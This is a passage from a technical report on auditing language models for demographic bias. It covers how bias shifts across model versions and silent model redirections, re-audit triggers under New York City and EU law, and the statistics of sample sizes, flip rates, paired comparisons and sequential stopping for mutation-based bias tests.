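The overall pattern of bias differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. Among the individual changes, only the two increases for DeepSeek remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. For DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, a year passed between the two tests, so the difference may not be due to the new model alone.

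DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The older model funded elite founders only slightly more often than others (a gap of 7 percentage points) but gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more. The newer model funded them far more often (a gap of 33 points) and gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

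The Mistral pair shows how the choice of measure can mislead. From the older model to its successor, the elite gap fell slightly in euros, but *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The successor's amounts varied much less, so a similar gap was larger relative to the variation.

An audit's results can change in as little as five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 in September to 0.88 in October, under the same name and settings. The share of its answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from about 5% to 28%. However, Facchini repeated each test only once, so this could be an unusually large random swing.

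Facchini argues from these results that bias belongs to a whole class of models, probably because they learn from similar data, while an audit describes one model on one date, so the bias persists after the audit is out of date. But if successors tend to inherit a bias, an old audit is still partly useful. It gives a good idea of the bias's direction, though not of its size or where in the decision it appears. That may be a small loss for a regulator who only wants to know whether a tool favours men or women, but it is a serious one for a regulator who sets a numerical limit. Facchini also worked out the theory after seeing the first two waves, so they don't count as an independent test of it.

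The argument applies to models that run on the developer's servers. If an organisation downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the model changes only when the organisation changes it, so the audit stays current until then.

### Newer models are not reliably fairer

Two other studies from 2026 give reasons to audit every release rather than assume that bias falls as models improve.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive generations of four families of open models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three wordings of the prompt. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, while sampling noise alone would produce an estimated change of 2.2 points. Almost half of the changes were for the worse.

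The fairness scores varied most, but Fan and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and nearly all of the change came from one of the two fairness benchmarks, BBQ, whose questions invite stereotyped answers. Gemma's BBQ score rose from 30% to 65% in one generation, while Qwen's fell from 65% to 43%. On the other benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, no score moved by more than 8 points. The BBQ score is the share of correct answers, so it can rise because a model interprets the questions more accurately, even if the model is no less biased. The study covers 12 models with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all small by current standards.

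Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, found a reversal within one model family. They had 12 models invent 10,000 people each, with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, job and main interest for each person. They then measured how strongly the first four details were linked to the last four, on a scale where 0 means no link and anything above 1 means a very strong one.

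| Model | Average strength of the links |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 |

GPT-4.1 was worse than GPT-3.5, although anyone who had followed the first three generations would have expected it to be the best yet. The averages also hide opposite trends. The link between gender and interests grew stronger with every generation, from 0.83 to 1.07, while the link between gender and social class was weaker in GPT-5 (0.40) than in GPT-3.5 (0.49). A tester who checked only one of these links would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

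Inventing characters is a different task from classifying a news story, so a model that writes stereotyped characters may still give the same label to both halves of a pair. Neither study measured flip rates, but they do show that a tester can't predict from the version number whether bias will rise or fall.

### How long does a model last?

The models in Facchini's first wave were available for fairly short periods. Gemini 2.0 Flash lasted about 16 months from release to shutdown, and Mistral Large 2411 about 18. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for Facchini's tests, withdrew the model from its pay-per-call service less than nine months after the model's release.

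Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of six companies to see how much warning they give before retiring a model.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
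| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice in their own policies, although OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. Three months is enough time to run almost any campaign on a successor, but it may not leave time to switch to another supplier if the campaign reveals a problem.

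A redirected model name is harder to notice than a shutdown because the old name still works. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that audited 3.7 in September would have been running a different model a few weeks later, and might not have known unless someone read Google's changelog. In Facchini's tests, the newer model had a larger elite premium (0.61 against 0.41) and favoured women more strongly (0.47 against 0.25).

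Some changes have no public date. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its server configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of the same model. Anthropic did announce one such change. On 1 July 2026, it brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter but the same weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

Facchini advises organisations to request a fixed version of a model, record which version answered each call, and treat any notice of a retirement or redirection as a reason to audit again. They should also keep the exact prompts, to rule out a change on their own side. These steps are sensible, but they would have missed the change in Claude Fable 5.1, whose recorded version stayed the same. Only another test can reveal a change like that. Running a test of Facchini's size every month would cost about $130 a year at Claude Fable 5.2's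 prices, which is cheap enough to check for changes between full campaigns.

### What triggers a new audit in law?

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that play a large part in choosing people for jobs or promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may not use such a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The rule doesn't require a new audit when the model changes. If a vendor replaces the language model inside a hiring tool a week after the audit, the employer can apparently rely on the old result for another 51 weeks.

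Unlike a mutation test, the audit compares the rates at which the tool selects different groups. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool passes 48% of men and 47% of women, the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, and must use records of real applicants when there are enough. An employer with three years of records therefore can't use a mutation test instead. Those records may also mix decisions from successive models, which could hide a bias that only the newest one has.

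Mutation tests could be more useful to an employer that is about to adopt a tool, because the city accepts test data at that stage. The NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says the department requires only a description of where such data came from. It also says that the employer, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit, and that the law requires no particular action if the audit finds a disparity.

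New York's State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of the city's AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may change, since WilmerHale expects the department that enforces the law to become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

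The European Union's AI Act ties reassessment to changes in a system rather than to a fixed schedule. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements in a procedure called a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that a new assessment is required after any "substantial modification". According to the Commission's *Recital 128*, this includes any change that may affect whether the system complies, such as a new software architecture.

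In principle, this suits language models better than an annual audit, because putting a new model inside a hiring tool could trigger an assessment at once. But the company that sells the tool has to know that the model has changed. Facchini reads the Act as requiring that company to monitor its system throughout the system's life, but not as requiring the model's developer to give a set period of notice. These duties don't cover uses outside the high-risk list, including Facchini's example of screening start-ups.

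These duties do not yet bind most high-risk systems. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes testing easier in the meantime, mainly for comparisons between real groups of people, since a mutation test supplies the demographic details itself.

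Fan and colleagues propose a stricter rule than either law. They would repeat the audit whenever a developer changes a model's weights, size, instruction training or the way it formats and divides up text. This is the most sensible trigger for a full campaign, but testers can apply it only to changes they know about, so an annual deadline is still useful to cover the rest.

### Days instead of weeks

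Time may limit testing before a model's release more than money does. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside evaluators report that some developers now give them days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and it accepts only a limited number of requests. These evaluators look for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but anyone testing for bias before release would face the same limits.

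With three days of access, the 142,130 calls of the financial campaign would take 33 calls a minute without a break, which is manageable. The legal campaign would need about 3,900 calls and 15.5 million input tokens a minute, far more than a shared, capped connection is likely to allow. The tester would also lose the half-price rate for bulk requests if the answers took too long to arrive. Three days also leave little time for people to read the flips, and even less for the developer to retrain the model.

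Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that dangerous models can do harm inside a laboratory before their release. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. That reason is weaker for bias, because a biased classifier harms few people until an organisation uses it. Earlier access would still give testers time to finish and developers time to respond, but each checkpoint tested would need its own campaign.

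## How large a random sample is enough?

A tester with three days and a capped connection can't make 16.8 million calls. The simplest way to cut the number is to test a random sample of pairs. About 50 pairs can be enough to find a flip, but measuring the flip rate precisely can take more than 20,000. The size of the corpus hardly affects how many are needed, because a random sample of 2,000 pairs gives almost exactly as precise an estimate of the flip rate for 15 million pairs as for 150,000.

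The examples below use flip rates of 0.6% and 6%, roughly the lowest and highest that Hadj Kacem and colleagues found for atomic changes. The examples start from the simplifying assumptions that every pair comes from a different original and that the model always gives the same answer to the same text. Many audits meet neither condition, so they need larger samples.

### Finding one flip

If a share *p* of all pairs flip, the chance that *n* random pairs include no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one flip, the tester needs

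n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

This comes to 498 pairs at a flip rate of 0.6% and 49 pairs at 6%. Each pair takes two calls, so the test needs about 1,000 calls at the lower rate and 100 at the higher. That is enough to refute a claim that a model never flips, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often the model does. At 0.6%, the 498 pairs would contain three flips on average, but finding one or six would not be unusual.

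### Measuring the flip rate

To estimate the rate within a margin *E* on either side, with 95% confidence, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Estimating a rate of 0.6% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 22,900 pairs. For a rate of 6%, the same margin takes 217,000 pairs, more than the 125,161 in the whole financial corpus. Few people need to distinguish 6.0% from 6.1%, though, and a margin of one percentage point takes only 2,170 pairs. In both the 0.6% case and this one, the margin is one sixth of the rate.

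Sampling saves the most on long documents. Suppose the legal publisher's model flips on 6% of pairs. Testing a sample of 2,170 pairs takes 4,340 calls and costs about $140 on Claude Fable 5.2, while the exhaustive campaign costs $540,000. The sample would yield about 130 flips, which one person could read in 22 hours at ten minutes each.

The formula requires an estimate of *p*, usually from a small pilot test, and a very small pilot can give an inaccurate one. *Instability Floors*, which measured how often a clinical agent disagrees with itself, first estimated the rate at 13.6% using four patient cases, then at 8.7% using sixteen. The lower rate raised the number of cases needed to expect 25 disagreements from 184 to 289.

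Other measures of bias need their own sample-size calculations. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimated the gap in a hate-speech classifier's accuracy between groups to within 0.02. This took 5,956 queries with random sampling within groups, but only 144 when they chose each batch of queries based on earlier answers.

### When no flip turns up

If a sample contains no flips, the formula for the margin gives zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never flips. Hariri and colleagues warn about such collapsing intervals in small tests. The tester should instead ask what flip rate would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no flips. That rate is

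upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A tester who finds no flips in 498 pairs can rule out a flip rate of 0.6% or more, and one who finds none in 49 pairs can rule out 6% or more. These sample sizes match those for finding one flip because the calculation is the same in reverse. The Bayesian method that Hariri and colleagues recommend, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely, gives almost the same limits.

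A tester who hopes to show that a model has a low flip rate should plan for more than 498 pairs. Even if the true rate is only 0.1%, there is a 39% chance that 498 pairs will include a flip. With one flip, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 / n, so ruling out a rate of 0.6% takes about 790 pairs.

### Comparing two releases

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new release flips more often than the old one. If the tester draws a fresh sample for each release, the number of pairs needed per release is

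n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flip rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The alternative is to run the same pairs on both releases. Let *b* be the share of pairs that flip only on the new release and *c* the share that flip only on the old one. The change in the flip rate is b − c, and

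n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The table assumes that the flip rate rises by half and that 80% of the old release's flips persist in the new one.

| Method | From 0.6% to 0.9% | From 6% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs for each release | 13,000 pairs per release, 51,900 calls | 1,210 pairs per release, 4,820 calls |
| Same pairs on both | 4,700 pairs, 18,800 calls | 463 pairs, 1,850 calls |

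Testing both releases on the same pairs, instead of on separate samples, saves more than 60% of the calls. A difficult sentence that flips on both releases then adds equally to both rates and does not change the difference between them. With separate samples, one release may look worse only because its sample happened to contain more difficult sentences.

The usual way to analyse such a comparison is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the pairs that behave differently on the two releases. If the releases are equally biased, each of these pairs is as likely to have flipped only on the new release as only on the old one. Suppose 15 pairs flip only on the new release and 5 only on the old. Twenty fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time, so this is moderate evidence of a change, whether the sample had 1,000 pairs or 10,000.

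*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the test to the accuracy of compressed models. In a typical case, where each model answers half the questions correctly and the two differ on 10% of them, testing both on the same questions rather than separate samples cuts the variance of the difference fivefold. With about 20,000 questions, the test could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points.

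The saving depends on how many flips the releases share. If they flipped on unrelated pairs, the two formulas would give the same number. McNemar's test can also miss an important change, because a release that fixes 50 old flips and introduces 50 new ones leaves the flip rate unchanged. The tester should report *b* and *c* as well as the difference between them.

### Seven mutants of one original are not seven independent tests

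Mutants of the same original share almost all their text. If the model finds a sentence borderline between positive and neutral, several different changes may tip it over, so seven mutants of one sentence provide less information than seven mutants of different sentences. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of mutants tested per original and ρ is the correlation between their results. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all mutants of an original behave alike. The table applies this to the 22,900 pairs that estimate a rate of 0.6% to within 0.1 points, with seven mutants per original.

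| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Pairs needed | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22,900 | 26,200 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 36,700 | 41,900 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 64,200 | 73,300 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 91,600 | 105,000 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 160,000 | 183,000 |

Testing one mutant per original avoids the correction and takes 45,800 calls. Testing all seven takes fewer calls only if the correlation is below about 0.13, even though the original runs only once for all of them.

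The correlation may well be higher than that. In the HInter experiments, each text had about 15 valid mutants, and 14.6% of mutants flipped. If those flips had been independent, about 90% of texts would have produced at least one, but only about 40% produced an intersectional flip. Part of this gap exists because the number of mutants varies between texts, but the figures still fit a correlation nearer 0.5 than 0.1.

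One mutant per original is therefore the safest default, but the result will match the flip rate over all pairs only if the tester gives more weight to originals with many mutants. A small random draw from the whole list of pairs works almost as well, because few originals come up twice. The financial corpus, though, has only 16,969 originals. One mutant of each would give a margin of about 0.12 points at a flip rate of 0.6%. A tester who wants a more precise estimate for other financial news would benefit more from new sentences than from extra mutants.

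If the tester has run many mutants per original, the margin of error has to account for mutants that share an original. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. For a mutation test, this means repeatedly drawing a random sample of originals with all their mutants, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the flip rate varies between samples.

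A test that ignores this problem can be unable to detect any bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared a White man with seven other identities, using six new cases and 50 from an older dataset. The six cases gave 30 or 60 pairs per comparison, but when the case is the unit of analysis, the strongest possible result is that all six point in the same direction. This happens by chance 2 times in 64, or 3.1%. With seven comparisons, the strictest threshold is 0.05 / 7, or 0.7%, so no result from those six cases could have been significant, however many times the models ran. Young and Matthews recognised this and relied on the other 50 cases.

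### A separate answer for every group

An overall flip rate can hide large differences between attributes. FinBERT flipped on 1.89% of the pairs that changed a body-related term but 0.25% of those that changed race. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one flip, a tester needs a random sample of about 160 body-related pairs, compared with 1,200 race pairs.

Each type of change needs its own sample, and three attributes give three atomic types and three intersectional ones. Measuring six rates of about 0.6% to within 0.1 percentage points takes 6 × 22,900, or about 137,000 pairs, which is more than the financial corpus contains. For 95% confidence that all six intervals are correct at once, the total rises to about 249,000. Drawing a set number of pairs from each type is better than sampling the whole corpus at random, because only 18% of the financial pairs involve a body-related term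 and a random 500 would include about 92 of them.

Hidden intersectional flips are rarer still. For FinBERT they make up about 0.23% of intersectional pairs, so a tester needs about 1,300 originals for a 95% chance of finding one. Running each original and its three mutants would take 5,300 calls. The tester can halve this by running the double change first, and the two single changes only if the double change causes a flip. That would happen for about ten of the 1,300 originals, so the total falls to around 2,650 calls.

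More comparisons also mean more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, the 1,386 comparisons in the main part of the pain study would produce about 69 "significant" results if no model had any bias. Young and Matthews used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, and none of the 1,386 remained significant. Holm's stricter procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm by comparing the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05 / k, the next with 0.05 / (k − 1), and so on. With seven comparisons, the strictest of these thresholds raises the sample size needed for each comparison by about 60%.

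These corrections work only if the tester counts every comparison, including the uninteresting ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies them to all the comparisons in a run so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

### Flips that have nothing to do with demographics

*Instability Floors* measured the rate of random flips by running a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 unchanged cases. Decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was lowest, at 2.2%, for sending a patient to intensive care and highest, at 17.9%, for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's developer nor its size predicted it. A tester therefore has to measure this rate for each model and each kind of decision.

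Comparing the flip rate with this background is harder than it looks. Suppose the model answers "positive" with probability q₀ for the original and q₁ for the mutant. Two runs of the same text differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and *Instability Floors* shows that

expected flip rate = average background of the two texts + (q₁ − q₀)²

If the mutation lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the background flip rates are 18% and 32%, averaging 25%. The expected flip rate is 26%, so a real shift of ten points adds only one point to the flip rate. If the mutation raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, the expected flip rate is 38%, which is below the original's background rate of 42%. A tester who reran only the originals would conclude that the mutation had no effect. Both the original and the mutated input need a second run, which doubles the number of calls.

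The direction of the flips is far more informative than their rate. A tester would need roughly 30,000 pairs for each rate to detect the shift from 0.9 to 0.8 by comparing a flip rate of 26% with a background of 25%. McNemar's test, which uses which half of each flipped pair got the "positive" answer, needs about 200 pairs if the shift is the same in all of them. This advantage disappears if shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

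Testers can also reduce the noise by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word each time. In *Instability Floors*, this removed all disagreement between runs for three of four models on a local machine and 89% of it for the fourth. But answers from a model on a company's servers still differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons. That is almost four times the lower flip rate used here, 0.6%, so a rate that low is very hard to measure on such a service. Temperature zero is also the wrong setting for auditing a product that uses a higher one. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed only 39% of the clinical agent's disagreement and required five times as many model calls.

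Testers can also rerun only the pairs that flip. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, reran 99,099 failed tests involving changes such as typing errors and paraphrases. Over ten runs, 28% failed every time and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that inconsistency is not a major concern, but more than a third of the failures occurred in half the runs or fewer. If people will read the list of flips, this check is worth doing because it takes few calls. At a flip rate of 0.6%, a sample of 22,900 pairs gives about 137 flips, and rerunning each pair nine more times takes about 2,500 calls. The check can't correct the flip rate, because the tester never reruns the pairs that happened to agree the first time.

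Repeated runs can't replace a neutral control, such as a paraphrase, because they don't show how the model reacts to a harmless edit. Yang and colleagues compared the two controls on 24 combinations of model, question and type of edit. In 14, the edit had a larger effect than repeated runs, but in 12 of those it did not have a larger effect than a paraphrase.

The neutral edit should also change about as much text as the demographic one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% when paraphrases changed 60% of the text instead of 5%. Compared with a paraphrase that rewrites half a sentence, almost any pronoun swap would look harmless.

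Comparing gender swaps with a neutral control also requires a large sample. Yang and colleagues used 919 exam questions. If flips from gender swaps and flips from paraphrases were unrelated, a sample of that size would reliably detect a difference between the two rates only if it were about 4.6 percentage points or more, so a real gender effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

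*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses 20 controls per case, each replacing words at random with others of equal length. This gives a steadier estimate of how often random changes flip the answer in each case, but takes 22 calls instead of 2. The paper counts a case as a "win" if the name swap flips the answer and the average control flips it less often, and treats a win rate above 55% as evidence of systematic bias. Because a win requires the name swap to flip the answer, a model whose answers flip in only 6% of name swaps could never reach that threshold, even if no control flipped. Subtracting the controls' flip rate from the name swap's would be a better test. Random words can also change the meaning, which makes them a less neutral control than paraphrases.

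### Stopping early

With an ordinary test, it is a mistake to check the results as they come in and stop when they look conclusive, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. A tester who checks ten times at equal intervals, using the 5% threshold each time, has about a 19% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist.

Sequential tests solve this by setting the stopping rules in advance. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a model's flip rate is closer to 0.6% or 6%. After each pair, the tester updates a score:

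- a flip adds ln(0.06 / 0.006) = 2.303
- no flip adds ln(0.94 / 0.994) = −0.056

The test stops and accepts the 6% rate when the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944, and accepts the 0.6% rate when it reaches −2.944. These limits keep the risk of wrongly accepting either rate at about 5%. The tester can accept the lower rate after 53 pairs without a flip, or the higher rate after two flips in the first 31 pairs. After a single flip, the tester continues to the 95th pair unless another flip occurs.

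A test with a fixed sample would need 103 pairs for the same protection. The sequential test needs about 43 on average if the true rate is 6% and 67 if it is 0.6%, although an unlucky run can need more than 103. It needs the fewest pairs when the model is clearly good or clearly bad. If the model's rate lies between 0.6% and 6%, the test takes longer and its choice between the two rates is less meaningful.

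A tester who wants an estimate can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. The tester can then check the interval after every pair and stop at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same number of pairs. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work that used confidence sequences to monitor fairness in systems already in use.

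Hariri and colleagues suggest adding runs until an interval is narrow enough. This is safer than stopping when the result looks favourable. But when flips are rare, the interval is narrowest in samples that happen to contain few of them, so the tester tends to stop early on samples that make the model look good. It is better to continue until the sample contains a set number of flips. With 100 flips, the tester can estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value. Reaching 100 flips takes around 1,700 pairs at a rate of 6% and 16,700 at 0.6%.

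### The failures a sample leaves out

Random sampling can measure how often a model flips with a tiny fraction of the tests an exhaustive campaign needs, but it can't list every flip. A random fifth of the pairs contains, on average, a fifth of the flips. At a rate of 0.6%, the financial corpus contains about 750 flips. A sample of 500 pairs would find about three of them, and a sample of 22,900 would find about 137.

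A random sample is more likely to catch a fault that recurs. If a model reacts badly to one word pair that occurs in 20 of the corpus's pairs, the larger sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, and the sample of 500 has an 8% chance. A fault that affects a single sentence has an 18% chance of appearing in the larger sample. A developer who wants to find 95% of the flips by random sampling has to run 95% of the pairs.

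## Can tests be chosen better than at random?

A tester who could tell in advance which pairs were likely to flip would find far more flips than a random sample does with the same number of calls. Researchers have tried several ways to do this within a single campaign, and they report saving from about 15% to about 97% of the tests. The largest savings come from a method that measures a gap between groups instead of looking for flips. The methods that do look for failures save less or have weaker evidence, and they distort the flip rate unless the tester corrects for how the method chose the pairs.

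### Lessons from code mutation testing

Engineers who mutate program code to grade their tests had the same problem decades earlier. *Sentinel* (2021) sorts their solutions into "do fewer" (run fewer mutants), "do faster" (speed up each run) and "do smarter" (stop a run before it finishes). Someone testing a model on a company's servers has little control over how it runs, so their main option is to run fewer mutants.

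The simplest way to run fewer tests is to take a random sample. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) cites experiments in which running a random 10% of the mutants reduced the tests' effectiveness by about 16% on Fortran programs and missed 26% of the faults in C programs. The sample therefore kept about three quarters or more of the benefit, whereas a tenth of the pairs in a bias campaign contains only a tenth of the flips. Code mutants overlap more, because a test that catches one usually catches many others. Bias tests overlap in this way only when many flips share a cause, such as a word pair that changes the model's output wherever it appears.

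Engineers also used fewer types of change. *Evaluating Random Mutant Selection at Class-Level in Projects with Non-Adequate Test Suites* (2016) cites experiments in which five types could replace the full set. The equivalent for bias testing would be a short list of word pairs that reveals nearly as much bias as the whole dictionary.

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system, which mutates only the lines a programmer has just changed and makes at most one mutant per line. It also skips code where programmers had found mutants unhelpful, such as statements that write to a log. Feedback from more than 20,000 programmers over six years raised the share of useful mutants from 15% to 89%. A bias tester could likewise delete a pair such as "CEO" and "Assistant" from the dictionary once reviewers have rejected its flips.

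Predicting which individual mutants will be useful has worked less well. In *Where Does the Budget Go?*, Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis (2026) tested two programs that learn to score mutants, and ran only the top-scoring 2% or 5%. The high scores clustered on a few lines. In about half of 1,692 small programs, none of the selected mutants was on the faulty line, and on larger programs the selection sometimes revealed fewer faults than a random one. They then took the best mutant from every line before taking a second from any, which helped most when the budget was smallest. In a bias campaign, each original sentence corresponds to a line, so if a ranking puts all 11 mutants of one sentence at the top, the tester should run one and move on to the next sentence.

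### Ranking the relations

In *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) ranked 11 metamorphic relations so that a tester with a limited budget could start with the ones most likely to fail. Some relations remove a demographic detail from a prompt, some add or replace one, and some only rephrase the prompt or reorder its words. The sentiment of the model's answer should stay the same under all of them.

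The ranking assumes that the more a relation alters the text, the more likely it is to alter the answer. For each relation, Giramata and colleagues compare every original with its mutant in six ways, average the results and add them up:

diversity score = wording + vocabulary + named entities + meaning + sentiment + tone

"Wording" measures how few words the two texts share, and "meaning" measures the distance between their numerical representations. None of the six requires running the model under test. The tester then runs the relations from the highest score to the lowest.

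Giramata and colleagues tested GPT-4.0 and LLaMA 3.0 on 500 questions that GPT-4.0 had written about education, work and health. Each question mentioned two sensitive attributes, such as age and occupation. Compared with a random order, the ranking improved fault detection by 22% and reduced the number of pairs the tester has to run to find the first failure by 15%.

That saving is small in absolute terms. If 30% of pairs fail, a tester who picks pairs at random will find a failure after three or four tries on average, so a 15% saving is about half a pair. Calculating the ranking took about 76 minutes. Running all 11 relations on all 500 questions takes about 6,000 calls, which would cost around 50 cents on GPT-6 Luna with answers of up to 150 tokens. Ranking could still be worthwhile for a slow or expensive model.

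The diversity ranking also started badly on GPT-4.0. Its fault detection rate was only 0.05 until the fourth relation raised it to 0.30, whereas an order based on the known faults started at 0.26. By the eighth relation, the diversity ranking had reached 0.38, against 0.30 for the random order, but a tester who could run only three relations would have seen little benefit. One of the relations near the top rephrases the context, which doesn't test for bias. Another replaces one sensitive attribute with its opposite, such as a male loan applicant with a female one, and is a much cleaner test.

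Giramata and colleagues also compared their ranking with a simpler one based on the number of characters that differ, and report that theirs detected faults 12% better. But their formula for the simpler ranking subtracts the difference from 1, which puts the relations that change the text least at the top. If the code follows the formula, the simpler ranking was in reverse order, which would explain why it did much worse than chance on GPT-4.0 (0.12 against 0.30). Similarly, the worked example for their own method adds two similarity scores where the method calls for differences, and so gives a total of 2.67 instead of 1.43.

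Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations, leaving out those about fairness, and found that a few relations consistently produced more failures than the others. However, only about 60% of the 937 failures they read were real faults. Ranking relations by failure rate alone would therefore favour those that produce faulty mutants. Suppose relation A fails on 20% of pairs and 40% of those failures are real faults, while relation B fails on 12% and 90% are real. B should go first, because it finds about 11 real faults per 100 pairs compared with A's 8, and it gives reviewers fewer failures to read.

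### Searching for the best combination

A ranking scores each relation separately, but some may work better together. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) uses genetic algorithms to look for good groups. A genetic algorithm starts with random candidates (here, 100 groups of relations), scores them, builds new ones by mixing the best and making random changes, and repeats the process many times. Hyun and colleagues tested robustness rather than bias, using 240 relations, such as introducing typing errors or replacing words with synonyms.

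The simplest of their four algorithms looks for the group with the lowest value of

score = 0.5 × (1 − A) + 0.5 × C

where C is the number of tokens used, scaled to between 0 and 1, and A is the share of texts on which the answer changed, multiplied by how similar the altered texts are to the originals. The similarity factor stops the search from favouring gibberish. In one of their examples, a change that garbles the text alters 68% of the answers, but its similarity is only 0.11, so A is 0.07. A milder change alters 33% of the answers with a similarity of 0.87, so A is 0.29.

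Hyun and colleagues ran the search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, for judging sentiment and summarising text. All four algorithms found better groups than random search on both models and both tasks, usually by a large margin. The best algorithm took 13 to 19 hours per search on the sentiment task, about three times as long as the others. The best groups repeatedly included the same few changes, such as writing "meet" as "m33t" or replacing words with synonyms, so others testing robustness could start with these.

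Each search used about 3.5 million tokens, or 12% of what the exhaustive campaign on the financial corpus would use. Some of these tokens aren't extra, since every pair the algorithm tries is also a test.

The method would work less well for bias, because flips are much rarer. Hyun and colleagues scored each group on 50 texts. At a flip rate of 0.6%, a relation has a 74% chance of producing no flips in 50 texts, so the search would mostly select relations by chance. Scoring relations by how far they shift the model's probabilities could help, since a shift can be measured even when the label stays the same.

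### Dividing the inputs into classes

Testers can also choose which texts to start from. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) adapts equivalence partitioning, a standard software testing technique that divides the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and tests a few from each. For age, the classes might be young, middle-aged and elderly, which avoids testing every age from 18 to 90. The number of tests avoided grows with the number of attributes. GenFair's eight attributes have three to five values each, which makes 120,000 possible combinations.

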